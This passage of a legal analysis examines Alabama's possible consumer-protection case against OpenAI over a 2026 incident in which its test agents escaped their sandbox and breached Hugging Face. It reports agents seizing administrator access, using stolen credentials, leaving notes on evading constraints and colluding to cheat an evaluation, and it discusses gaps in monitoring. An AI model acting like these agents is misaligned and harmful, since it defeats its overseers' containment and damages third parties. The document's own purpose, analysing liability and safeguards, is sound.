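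This is the best deception argument in the public record, but it has gaps. A system card reports on particular models, and OpenAI does not identify all the models behind the June compromise. It says only that an agent running the internal research model used the stolen administrator access to create a lasting account. If GPT-5.6 agents also took part, the omission would be much more serious, because OpenAI would have left relevant misconduct out of a report on how those models behave. The records of other intrusions that Alabama has requested should show whether they did.

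OpenAI could also argue that the people who wrote the card did not know about the problem. It says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Ignorance would not excuse a misleading statement under the federal test, but it might influence an Alabama judge, especially one who thinks the state has to prove knowledge. Still, OpenAI could not claim that the whole company was unaware, because it knew enough by 6 July to warn Artifactory's developer.

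Describing an unpatched flaw can help attackers, so OpenAI had a legitimate reason to withhold some details. It could have avoided that risk with a general statement, for example that agents in a recent test had gained unauthorised control of an internal service and that the company was strengthening its containment.

OpenAI disclosed the breach the day after linking it to its own agents, but it did not publish the earlier warnings until its technical report of 26 August. Uber, by contrast, concealed a 2016 data breach for about a year while the FTC was investigating its security, and the FTC expanded its case as a result. OpenAI's five weeks of incomplete disclosure during an investigation are much easier to defend, particularly because it had promised a fuller report.

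### The safeguards OpenAI's customers had

OpenAI's best defense is that most of its promises were about its products, which had the safeguards it described. In the system card, OpenAI says that commercial versions of GPT-5.6 have classifiers that can stop a dangerous answer while the model is writing it, and that the company can restrict or ban suspicious accounts. The July agents ran without classifiers, but only in a test, so on this argument their use did not deceive customers about the products.

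OpenAI had also explained this practice in advance. The *Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI tests dangerous capabilities on versions of its models that almost never refuse for safety reasons, to estimate what a determined attacker could get from them. It warns that models with advanced hacking skills might bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services". This warning helps OpenAI in a deception case, because a company that publicly identifies a risk is less likely to have misled people about it. However, it may hurt OpenAI in a case about inadequate safeguards, because it shows that the company could foresee this kind of escape.

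In the same document, OpenAI also promised to require safeguards against misalignment before any "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cybersecurity capability. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developers' intentions, as happened in July. This promise concerns OpenAI's own use of its models, so the safeguards on ChatGPT do not satisfy it.

Alabama could point out that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, which is large-scale by any ordinary standard. OpenAI would probably answer that testing a model is different from deploying it and, more convincingly, that these safeguards are also meant to prevent severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Alabama would also have to check which wording was in force in July 2026, because OpenAI had committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year.

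### Whether the statements mattered to customers

A false statement is deceptive only if it is material. Someone paying for ChatGPT to help with letters or homework may not care how OpenAI isolates its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI reports that the breach did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. The false promises in the Zoom and Uber cases concerned customers' own conversations and travel records, which they had an obvious reason to care about.

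Alabama could invoke the FTC's presumption that express claims and safety information are material. OpenAI would try to rebut it by arguing that the danger was to other companies, not to ChatGPT users. Some customers choose products partly for ethical reasons, and some might have left OpenAI if they had known that its agents kept escaping. The state would need evidence of this, such as customer surveys or internal research showing that OpenAI's reputation for safety helped sell subscriptions.

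The argument is stronger for customers who use GPT-5.6 as an agent on their own computers. They give it access to files and passwords, so they have good reason to care whether it stays within limits. If OpenAI knew the model had broken out of a test environment and did not tell them, the omission could easily affect how much access they allowed it.

But OpenAI had already warned these customers in the system card that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what a user intended, and had advised people to supervise it on long tasks. It gave examples from its own staff's use, including one where the model deleted data on machines the user had not named and another where it copied login credentials without permission. It added that such behaviour was rare. A customer who read this would have known about the general tendency, but not that agents had taken control of one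 of OpenAI's internal services. Alabama would have to persuade a court that the takeover was so much more serious than the disclosed behaviour that knowing about it would change what a reasonable customer would do.

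## Inadequate safeguards as an unconscionable or unfair practice

Alabama might argue that OpenAI ran its July tests so carelessly that the testing itself was unlawful, even if the company never misled a customer. The Office of the Alabama Attorney General hinted at this argument in August, when it described the model as operating "without reasonable controls or oversight". The public evidence of carelessness is much stronger than the evidence of deception, but the legal basis is weaker. The Alabama Act bans "unconscionable" practices but does not expressly ban careless or even unfair ones, and courts usually reserve "unconscionable" for worse conduct.

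### What "unconscionable" means in Alabama

Of the act's 27 unlawful practices, only the catch-all clause uses the word "unconscionable", and the act does not seem to define it. No prominent Alabama decision appears to have applied the word to a company's security or product testing. A judge would therefore probably start with contract law, where Alabama's courts have more experience with it.

A judge can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. In *Layne v. Garner* (1992), the Alabama Supreme Court considered whether one side lacked a meaningful choice, whether the terms unreasonably favoured the other side, whether the two had unequal bargaining power, and whether the terms were oppressive or patently unfair. These factors do not fit the breach, because Hugging Face did not agree to let OpenAI's agents in.

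Alabama could reply that the catch-all clause covers any unconscionable "act or practice", so "unconscionable" must apply to more than contracts. A possible model is Texas's consumer-protection law, which defines an unconscionable action as one that takes advantage of a consumer's lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity "to a grossly unfair degree". Alabama might use that definition to argue that OpenAI, to develop its models faster, exposed people to a danger they could not have known about. But the state would still have to identify consumers whom OpenAI took advantage of, and show gross unfairness, which requires much more than a mistake.

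### Whether the act also covers unfair practices

A violation is easier to prove under the FTC Act, which bans "unfair" practices, because a practice can be unfair without being shocking. Alabama's legislature left the word "unfair" out of its statute. Florida's legislature banned both unconscionable and unfair practices, which suggests that the two words mean different things.

OpenAI could go further and argue that Alabama always has to prove deception, but this argument is weak. It would rest on the opening words of the list in the Code of Alabama's *Unlawful Trade Practices* (2022), "The following deceptive acts or practices", which might seem to describe everything on the list. But clause 17 covers a seller who takes payment and ships the goods late, even if the seller always meant to send them. And if an unconscionable practice also had to be deceptive, the word "unconscionable" would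 add nothing to "false, misleading, or deceptive", which follow it in the same clause.

The state's best argument for applying the federal standard is the "great weight" instruction in section 8-19-6. The federal provision it refers to covers unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, and the legislature did not limit the instruction to deception. But the Code of Alabama's *Interpretation* (2021) qualifies the instruction with "where applicable". OpenAI would argue that decisions about the word "unfair" do not apply to a statute that omits the word.

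OpenAI could also cite a later Alabama law, passed in 2018, that required businesses to take reasonable measures to protect sensitive personal data and to notify people of breaches. The law made failure to notify people a violation of the Alabama Act but did not do the same for poor security. OpenAI could argue that legislators therefore did not regard poor security alone as an unlawful trade practice. Alabama could answer that the legislators were thinking about stolen personal records, not about containing AI agents.

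A judge might treat "unconscionable" as separate from deception and use the federal unfairness cases as guidance, but require more serious fault than those cases do. Alabama would then have to satisfy the federal test and also prove the more serious fault.

### The federal unfairness test

Congress wrote the test into section 5(n) of the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if:

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
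- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves; and
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company made a false statement or meant to harm anyone. It can cite established public policy as evidence, but not as its main reason for calling a practice unfair.

Whether the breach substantially injured any consumers is a difficult question. If it did, the second condition would be easy to meet, because Hugging Face's users could not have protected themselves against tests they didn't know about.

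The third condition depends on how the court describes the practice. If the practice is testing how well models can hack, the benefits are large because OpenAI uses the results to design safeguards. If the practice is running those tests without watching the agents closely, the benefits are mainly the time and money OpenAI saved, which can be substantial. OpenAI wrote in its July disclosure that its emergency restrictions came "at the cost of research velocity", and it later reported significant costs and delays from improving its security.

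One missing safeguard would probably have been fairly cheap to add. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitors on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its staff's coding work with agents. These programs check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. In its August post, OpenAI acknowledges that the monitors did not run on the tests involved in the breach. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

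That estimate is less damaging to OpenAI than it appears, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the breach and, for its investigation, specifically improved the monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour seen in July. The version available in early July might have missed some of the activity. Alabama would need to test that version, or at least see OpenAI's records of how well it worked.

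### Weak security in Wyndham and LabMD

Federal courts have applied the unfairness test to computer security in two important cases. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, heard *FTC v. Wyndham* in 2015. Hackers had broken into the computers of Wyndham, a hotel company, three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken the payment card details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls where it should have.

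The judges rejected Wyndham's argument that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals attack the business itself. They held that a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even if someone else causes it more directly. They also rejected Wyndham's complaint that the FTC had never told businesses exactly what security they needed. Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct might break the statute, they said, and could hardly claim surprise after the second hack. Because they ruled before any trial, they decided only that the FTC's claim could proceed. Wyndham settled later that year.

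*LabMD v. FTC* (2018) matters more to Alabama because the Eleventh Circuit, which covers the state, decided it. An employee of LabMD, a medical testing laboratory in Georgia, installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with 9,300 people's personal information. The FTC found LabMD's security unfair and ordered it to set up a reasonable security programme. The court cancelled the order because the FTC had not told LabMD which specific acts to stop, so a judge would have had no clear standard for enforcing it.

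The Eleventh Circuit assumed, without deciding, that negligent security can be an unfair practice. It wrote that a finding of unfairness must rest on a well-established legal policy found in the Constitution, a statute or judge-made law, and it understood the FTC to be relying on the law of negligence. The result did not depend on this requirement, so other courts may not adopt it. If an Alabama judge adopted it, the state would have to show roughly that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have against a foreseeable danger to others.

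*LabMD* also affects what Alabama could ask a court to order. The fifteen attorneys general wanted OpenAI to stop its exploitation tests until it could run them in "a controlled and responsible way". An order with that wording would be about as vague as the FTC's order in *LabMD*. The state would do better to request specific measures, such as a ban on connecting test machines to any service that can reach the internet, or a requirement to stop a test as soon as an agent escapes the test environment.

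#### When a company's own software is the attacker

Wyndham and LabMD both failed to protect personal information they held, in Wyndham's case from criminals. OpenAI failed to contain its own agents, but it was not looking after Hugging Face's data.

Unfairness law can still protect people who are not a company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld a judgment against a company whose website let people create cheques without properly proving that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to draw money from people who had never dealt with the company. Neovi supplied the means to create the fraudulent cheques and had good reason to know about the fraud, though it did not write the cheques itself.

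OpenAI is in a worse position than Wyndham because no outside criminal took part, and OpenAI itself had trained the models, set the task and supplied the computers. But it can argue that it was running a private research test, whereas Wyndham's failure arose from taking payments from guests and Neovi's from a service it offered to the public. *Wyndham* supports the general argument that poor security can be unfair, but no court seems to have applied it to a company whose own AI agents attacked someone else.

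### The warnings before the breach

If the case depended on negligence, the most important question would be what OpenAI knew before its agents escaped on 8 July. OpenAI published most of the relevant dates in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | An agent in a training run used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file | OpenAI does not say when it learned of this |
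| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw some unauthorised internet access and an agent using the message board |
| 26 June | Agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory | Nobody appears to have noticed that day |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
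| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents put Artifactory out of action | Staff found that agents had taken control of it |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and fixed the known flaw | Leaders of the response did not understand that agents were communicating, or why it mattered |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests | It believed it had fixed the problem |

In hindsight, the events of May look like obvious warnings, especially because the agents were already using other people's Hugging Face credentials. On 26 May they found six more credentials and used some to set up a program on Hugging Face that relayed their internet traffic. But OpenAI may have discovered this only after the breach, when it searched old records. It also reports no evidence linking that activity to the later attack.

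The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is harder to explain. The monitoring tool had worked, and the staff who investigated saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The agents kept using their administrator access until the outage on 4 July.

Evidently the findings of the on-call staff, and of the internal team in May, did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage, or the leaders did not understand them. This is probably a weak defence to negligence, because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. It could matter more to whether OpenAI acted unconscionably, because a company that fails to put scattered warnings together is careless, but not reckless in the way it would be if its managers understood the warnings and carried on.

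OpenAI also kept developing the models between these warnings. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled the dates from an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference. He reports that OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June, about two weeks after the internal team had seen agents on the internet. That model, apparently the one behind the later breach, had access to Artifactory and the messages earlier agents had left there.

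OpenAI's training may have made matters worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward for success. This shows that OpenAI helped create the tendency it later failed to contain, but it is weak evidence of notice because the company appears to have discovered the pattern only afterwards.

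#### The fixes and the restart

OpenAI made substantial repairs in early July, revoking the agents' credentials and limiting the requests they could make. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Axios reports that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem, and the repairs and failed attempts gave it some reason to think so.

But OpenAI restarted the tests the next day, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. OpenAI states that it had "tested and validated" the isolated environment, but it does not say when, or whether it did so again after the rebuild. An obvious precaution would have been to have a few closely watched agents try to break out before launching tens of thousands. If OpenAI skipped that step, its decision to restart would be strong evidence of negligence.

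OpenAI has come close to admitting fault. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". Alabama's lawyers would surely prefer the blog post's wording, because negligence concerns what a company should have done. OpenAI would point out that both sentences refer to "the benefit of hindsight", and that courts do not judge reasonable care in hindsight.

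OpenAI's later improvements would be harder to use against it. The company now expects staff to pause a test if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, which might well have stopped the run on 27 June. But courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of earlier negligence, partly because companies might otherwise avoid making them. Alabama could still introduce the new rule as evidence for other purposes, for example if OpenAI claimed that a quicker shutdown had been impractical.

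### The "red flags" in the attorneys general's letter

The fifteen attorneys general wrote in the 3 August letter, issued by the Iowa Attorney General's Office, that OpenAI was "on notice of the risks". They cited three red flags, all from Reuters. OpenAI's later reports support the general accusation better than they support some of the individual examples.

The first was the notes on how to get free of OpenAI's internal constraints. The attorneys general left out Reuters' caveat that it could not connect the notes to the breach. OpenAI has since reported that it trained the internal research model while the board was in use and that agents running this model built a new board on 8 July, which establishes much of the connection. If the notes Reuters described were on the original board, which seems likely, the attorneys general were right to treat them as a warning.

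They also wrote that in earlier tests, monitoring systems "had been disconnected". Neither the letter nor CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which retells the Reuters article, makes clear whether people or agents disconnected them. Staff who did so might have been reckless, while an agent that did so would have given OpenAI a very clear warning. OpenAI's August reports do not confirm either version, so this red flag remains unproven. The reports do reveal a different gap, the lack of chain-of-thought monitoring on these tests.

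The remaining example was that OpenAI ran several tests at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. This may help explain why nobody noticed the escape in July. It does not explain the decision of 27 June, when staff had the relevant information but judged it badly, even though a tool had flagged the suspicious activity and they had correctly traced it to its source.

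The attorneys general were also too confident in writing that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that the test environment was secure, since OpenAI said it had tested the environment. Their letter did not mention the best evidence, the 27 June alert and the outage that followed, because OpenAI had not yet published it. Both would make a stronger complaint than the Reuters examples.

### Who discovered the breach

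The attorneys general's and OpenAI's accounts of the discovery seem to conflict. According to the attorneys general, OpenAI did not realise that its own products were responsible until Hugging Face had independently detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. In its July disclosure, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally".

The attorneys general had the order of events right, since Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI made the connection. But they could give the impression that Hugging Face identified the culprit, when OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation, so it might eventually have identified OpenAI on its own.

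OpenAI's sentence was accurate only if read generously. In context, "this anomalous activity" seems to mean the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's monitoring tool had flagged agents attacking the company's own systems, activity that OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the breach. Staff therefore discovered their agents' role in the breach while investigating that separate activity.

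For a negligence claim, the delay after 13 July matters less than the delay before it. Hugging Face had ended the attack by 13 July, so faster discovery after that would mainly have led to earlier disclosure. But the agents were on the internet for about three days before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. If OpenAI had noticed them on 8 July, it could probably have prevented the breach.

### Whose act the breach was

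OpenAI could argue that the breach was not its practice because nobody at the company ordered or wanted it. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins observes that hacking is a crime only when a person does it knowingly, and that the law on hacking by AI is unclear. This is a good point about criminal law, but it helps OpenAI less here because a practice can be unfair even if the company did not intend the harm.

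Critics have objected to describing the agents as independent actors. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." In Scientific American, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward argued that the agent had not gone rogue but had done what OpenAI asked. Cools makes the stronger argument, because OpenAI had not asked the agents to break into another company. They were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, but their instructions limited them to one flaw in each task.

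Existing law offers little support for treating software as a separate wrongdoer. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and academics, wrote in its 2006 restatement of agency law that computer programs are instruments of the people who use them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own bad advice. California has gone further. Since January 2026, its law has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, although they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Alabama does not seem to have a similar statute, but its judges would probably be reluctant to treat OpenAI's agents as separate from the company.

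This does not make OpenAI automatically liable for whatever its agents do. The owner of a machine is not usually at fault for a malfunction that reasonable care would not have prevented. Alabama would still have to identify something that people at OpenAI did wrong.

The state could avoid much of the argument by challenging how OpenAI ran the agents rather than what the agents did. The FTC took this approach in *Wyndham*, where it challenged a hotel company's poor security and did not accuse the company of stealing guests' card details. Alabama could challenge OpenAI's practice of running hacking agents with reduced safeguards, a shared service that could reach the internet, and too little monitoring. People at OpenAI chose these arrangements and used them for many tests, so it would be hard to call them accidental. The agents' behaviour would then matter mainly for whether OpenAI should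 have foreseen it.

#### What the agents' motives add

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main motive was to learn how to trick the test's scorer. Hugging Face, without access to the agents' recorded reasoning, reached the broadly similar conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation (summary quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

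Wijk and colleagues also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined anyway because they expected the attack to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon took part. OpenAI reports that some other agents refused.

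OpenAI could compare the agents that took part to employees who knowingly disobey instructions, but this would only partly help its case. Employers are often liable for what employees do while trying to complete their work, even if they use forbidden methods, and the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. OpenAI calls this kind of cheating a long-standing problem that it has studied extensively, including in work from a decade ago. It therefore had good reason to expect cheating, though not necessarily on this scale.

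The investigation also makes OpenAI's failure to notice the escape harder to excuse. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Their reasoning was often explicit, so it contained plenty of evidence for a person or monitor to find.

However, Alabama could not treat the investigation as a judgment of OpenAI's safeguards, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded that subject and the quality of the company's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their data were nearly all from July and revealed little about the warnings in May and June.

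### The defence that the flaw was unknown

OpenAI's main defence on the facts is that the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. It writes that its controls "balanced security and utility based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". No company can repair a flaw before someone finds it. The failings the FTC alleged against Wyndham, such as easily guessed passwords, were much more basic.

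The defence is weaker because this was not the first escape. On 26 June agents had taken over the same service through a different flaw that was also unknown at the time. By 6 July OpenAI knew that its agents could find new flaws in Artifactory. In negligence law, a defendant usually needs to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. Even without knowing what the next flaw would be, OpenAI could see that there might be one and that it needed another barrier in case Artifactory failed again.

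OpenAI now accepts this principle, advising in the security lessons of its technical report that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It had some other controls in July. On 9 July, for example, its network restrictions blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through Artifactory, a service inside the restricted network that could still connect to the outside world.

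The company can argue more persuasively that the danger had not seemed serious. It describes the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. If staff knew only that earlier agents had looked for missing files and overloaded a server, they might reasonably have regarded an escape as a nuisance rather than a threat to other companies. Its competitors may have underestimated the danger too. Axios reports that, after the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing.

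Common industry practice is relevant to negligence but does not excuse it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI would find it especially hard to rely on custom because it already used chain-of-thought monitors elsewhere in its work.

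Alabama could make a respectable case for negligence from the public record, relying mainly on the decision of 27 June and the quick restart. It would have more trouble showing that OpenAI acted unconscionably, because the company investigated the alert, repaired the flaw it knew about and promptly warned the developer. That assessment could change if internal messages showed that managers understood on 7 July that agents kept reaching the internet, and restarted the tests anyway to keep to a schedule. OpenAI's conduct would then look more like knowingly putting other people's systems at risk than poor judgement.

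## Commerce, consumers and harm in Alabama

The Alabama Act bans certain practices "in the conduct of any trade or commerce". Selling ChatGPT is plainly commerce, but testing an unreleased model may not be. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has identified an Alabama resident whose data the agents took. The lack of known victims would not by itself defeat a case, because the attorney general can seek an injunction or a penalty without proving that anyone was hurt. It would make the case less valuable and make it harder to explain why Alabama should bring it.

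### What counts as trade or commerce

*Section 8-19-3* of the Code of Alabama (2023) defines "trade or commerce" broadly. The term includes advertising, buying, selling, distributing and offering goods or services, and the list is not exhaustive. It applies to things of value "wherever situated" and to "any trade or commerce affecting the people of this state". OpenAI therefore could not avoid the act merely because it is based in California. But the act does not cover an activity, such as burglary, that affects Alabamians without being trade or commerce.

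A consumer is "any natural person who buys goods or services for personal, family, or household use". Someone in Mobile who pays for ChatGPT to plan holidays and help with homework is a consumer. A company such as Hugging Face is not, nor is a law firm that pays for ChatGPT for its staff. It is unclear whether people who use the free version count, because they have not bought anything.

The definition complicates a deception claim. Customers who let GPT-5.6 work on their own computers have the most reason to care whether OpenAI's agents stay within limits, but many of them presumably use it for their jobs. A freelance programmer who pays for GPT-5.6 to write code for clients would probably not be a consumer.

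This matters less to the attorney general than to a private plaintiff. The word "consumer" does not appear in the catch-all clause or in the provisions on injunctions and state penalties. The term mainly limits who can recover damages, although the federal tests that guide Alabama's judges also focus on consumers.

### Selling, testing and research

Selling a ChatGPT subscription to an Alabamian is clearly commerce, because the definition mentions advertising, selling and performing a service. Offering the free version is probably "distribution". But nothing went wrong with those sales in July, so to use them Alabama would have to find something deceptive or unconscionable in how OpenAI sold the service, such as a false statement about its safeguards.

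Testing a model that OpenAI plans to sell is a closer question, because the definition does not mention testing or development. Alabama could argue that a manufacturer that tests a product before selling it is conducting its trade. OpenAI's best justification for these tests is that they help it design safeguards before release, which makes Alabama's argument easier by tying the tests to sales. The company could reply that testing involves no dealings with anyone and that customers receive only the finished product.

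GPT-5.6 Sol is close to this case. It came out in July, the month of the attack (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI would emphasise that no customer could have bought the tested version, which had reduced safeguards. A carmaker that removes the speed limiter from a production car is still testing the car it sells, but a crash would reveal less about the cars on the road. A judge could reasonably treat the GPT-5.6 tests as part of OpenAI's trade, but this model powered only about 5 per cent of the attacking agents.

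The internal research model, which OpenAI says it never meant to release, is the hardest case. Alabama would have to argue that research is part of the business of a company that sells AI. This makes some commercial sense, because a company may use what it learns from a prototype in its next product. But the argument has no obvious limit, since hiring staff and renting offices also help a company sell things. The state would do better to look for a direct link, such as a plan to use the prototype's training methods in a particular product. Its request for all materials on the model should produce evidence of such a link if there is any.

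A deception claim could avoid much of this problem. If OpenAI misdescribed its testing to people who were buying subscriptions, those sales would satisfy the commerce requirement, and it would matter little whether the company planned to sell the model it was testing. A claim that the tests were unconscionable has better public evidence, but the requirement would be harder to meet because the tests themselves would have to be commerce.

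### What the agents took from Hugging Face

In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face said the agents had accessed some internal datasets and service credentials, but it had not yet established whether they had reached customer data. It gave a fuller answer in its technical timeline of 27 July, and Schneier reprinted the timeline's summary. OpenAI added details in August.

| Type of information | Hugging Face's account | OpenAI's account |
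|---|---|---|
| Company credentials, code and systems | Service credentials, secrets, an internal database, production clusters and some code repositories | Credentials for cloud services, the company's private network and staff messaging; four private code repositories; code run on 41 production "workers" |
| Customer content | Five datasets, apparently connected with the cybersecurity tests ExploitGym and CyberGym | Two private CyberGym files, of 16 and 731 megabytes, and rows from private datasets |
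| Customer records | Operational metadata about searches | Limited results from a database |
| Identity, financial or medical records | None reported | None reported |

The accounts are broadly consistent, but the companies count differently. Hugging Face gives a total of five customer datasets, while OpenAI describes individual actions without a total. One GPT-5.6 agent read ten protected rows from a dataset used to evaluate models, and it is unclear whether that dataset is among the five. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that readers can easily mistake the five datasets for the full extent of the intrusion. They are only the customer content, and the agents got much further into Hugging Face's own systems.

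The stolen credentials were probably the most serious loss. The agents used one to change a private code repository and propose adding the change to Hugging Face's software. The change never reached the live service, but if it had, the breach could have affected many more people.

OpenAI also reports that agents running the internal research model accessed Hugging Face's staff messaging platform, but does not say what they read there. Workplace messages often contain personal details, so this omission is perhaps the largest gap in the evidence that the agents took no sensitive personal information. The gap concerns Hugging Face's employees and contacts more than its users.

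Other people could also have seen some of the stolen material. The agents passed files to one another through public repositories. For *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, the security company HiddenLayer collected more than 500 items that the agents had left there. The agents encrypted some of what they stored, including the 16-megabyte file, but one GPT-5.6 agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Alabama should ask who downloaded these files before they were removed.

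#### Accounts on other services

The agents also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The security company Adversa AI reports that the agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two.

The relay belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. The customer had left a program open to anyone on the internet, and an agent took control of the customer's part of the service but did not compromise Modal's own platform. The agents used the storage account from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI does not name the service that hosted it, but found no evidence of harm there beyond the use of the account. OpenAI has not said where the four account holders live.

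### Whether this was a massive data breach

The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced it would examine whether OpenAI posed "an ongoing risk of substantial harm to the citizens of the state". It did not name anyone in Alabama who had already been harmed.

Some of Hugging Face's users surely live in Alabama, and the search metadata could include traces of their activity. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, the codes that give software access to their accounts, which would have taken a little time. Both harms are small. Hugging Face promised to contact affected customers directly, so it should know whether any of them are in Alabama, and the state could ask it.

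"Massive" fairly describes the agents' effort. OpenAI reports that they went from running code on one worker to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours. But most of their thousands of actions failed, according to Forlini. She also quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agents had run every destructive cloud command in a simulation mode, which shows what a command would do without executing it.

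The known loss of data was much smaller than in the *Wyndham* case, where hackers took hundreds of thousands of customers' payment details. The two CyberGym files total 747 megabytes and contain material for hacking tests, not records about people.

### Alabama's data breach law

Alabama has a separate law on stolen personal data, the State of Alabama's *Alabama Data Breach Notification Act of 2018* (2018). It applies when someone without authority acquires electronic data containing "sensitive personally identifying information". This means an Alabama resident's name together with at least one of the following:

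- a Social Security, tax, passport, driver's licence or similar identification number;
- a bank account or payment card number, with any code needed to use it;
- information about the person's health or medical treatment;
- a health insurance number;
- a username or email address, with the password or security answer for an account likely to contain sensitive information.

Encrypted information does not count unless the organisation knows, or has reason to know, that the key was taken too.

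Source code, cloud credentials and hacking tests do not fit this definition. The closest match is a set of 14 Hugging Face user credentials that an agent found in a public dataset on 10 July and shared with other agents. Even these would count only if they belonged to named Alabamians and gave access to accounts likely to contain, for instance, financial or medical details. An account for sharing AI models probably would not contain such details.

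#### Which company would have to notify people

The law places its main duties on a "covered entity", an organisation that acquires or uses sensitive information of this kind. If someone steals the information and the theft is reasonably likely to cause substantial harm, the organisation must notify the affected residents. It generally has 45 days from determining that a breach occurred and is likely to cause such harm. If it has to notify more than 1,000 people, it must also tell the attorney general. A contractor that stores information for another organisation must report a breach to that organisation within ten days.

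Hugging Face held the data and knows who its users are, so any duty to notify them would fall mainly on Hugging Face, even though it was the victim. Based on the published evidence, it probably had no such duty in Alabama. OpenAI holds information about its own customers but reports that the breach did not affect their data.

Alabama could argue more literally that if OpenAI's agents had collected protected information, OpenAI would have "acquired" it and might itself be a covered entity. This argument seems weak because the legislature told organisations to send notices to the addresses in their own records, which suggests it was thinking of the organisation that loses the data. OpenAI would not normally have addresses for Hugging Face's users.

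Marshall did not cite this law in the subpoena, but he can still investigate a failure to notify because it also violates the Alabama Act. But Hugging Face would have most of the evidence. A covered entity that decides it does not have to notify people must record that decision in writing and keep the record for at least five years. If Hugging Face is a covered entity, its record would be a more direct way to check for Alabamian victims than anything in OpenAI's files.

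The Alabama Act also limits penalties. Under its penalty section, a company can face up to $500,000 per breach for knowingly failing to notify people and, separately, up to $5,000 for each day it fails to take reasonable steps to comply.

### Whether the state must prove injury

*Section 8-19-8* of the Code of Alabama (2023) allows the attorney general to sue for an injunction if he has "reason to believe" that someone has violated, is violating or is about to violate the Alabama Act. Neither this section nor the one on civil penalties requires an injured consumer.

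Marshall therefore does not have to wait for OpenAI's agents to harm an Alabamian, but he would have to prove an unlawful practice, and a practice is not unlawful just because it is dangerous. The words "about to" refer to a future violation, not a future injury. The state could try to stop OpenAI if it were about to repeat a misleading safety claim, but to stop another risky test, the state would first have to show that running it would be unlawful. The risk could help show this if the court borrowed the federal unfairness standard, which covers practices that are likely to cause substantial injury.

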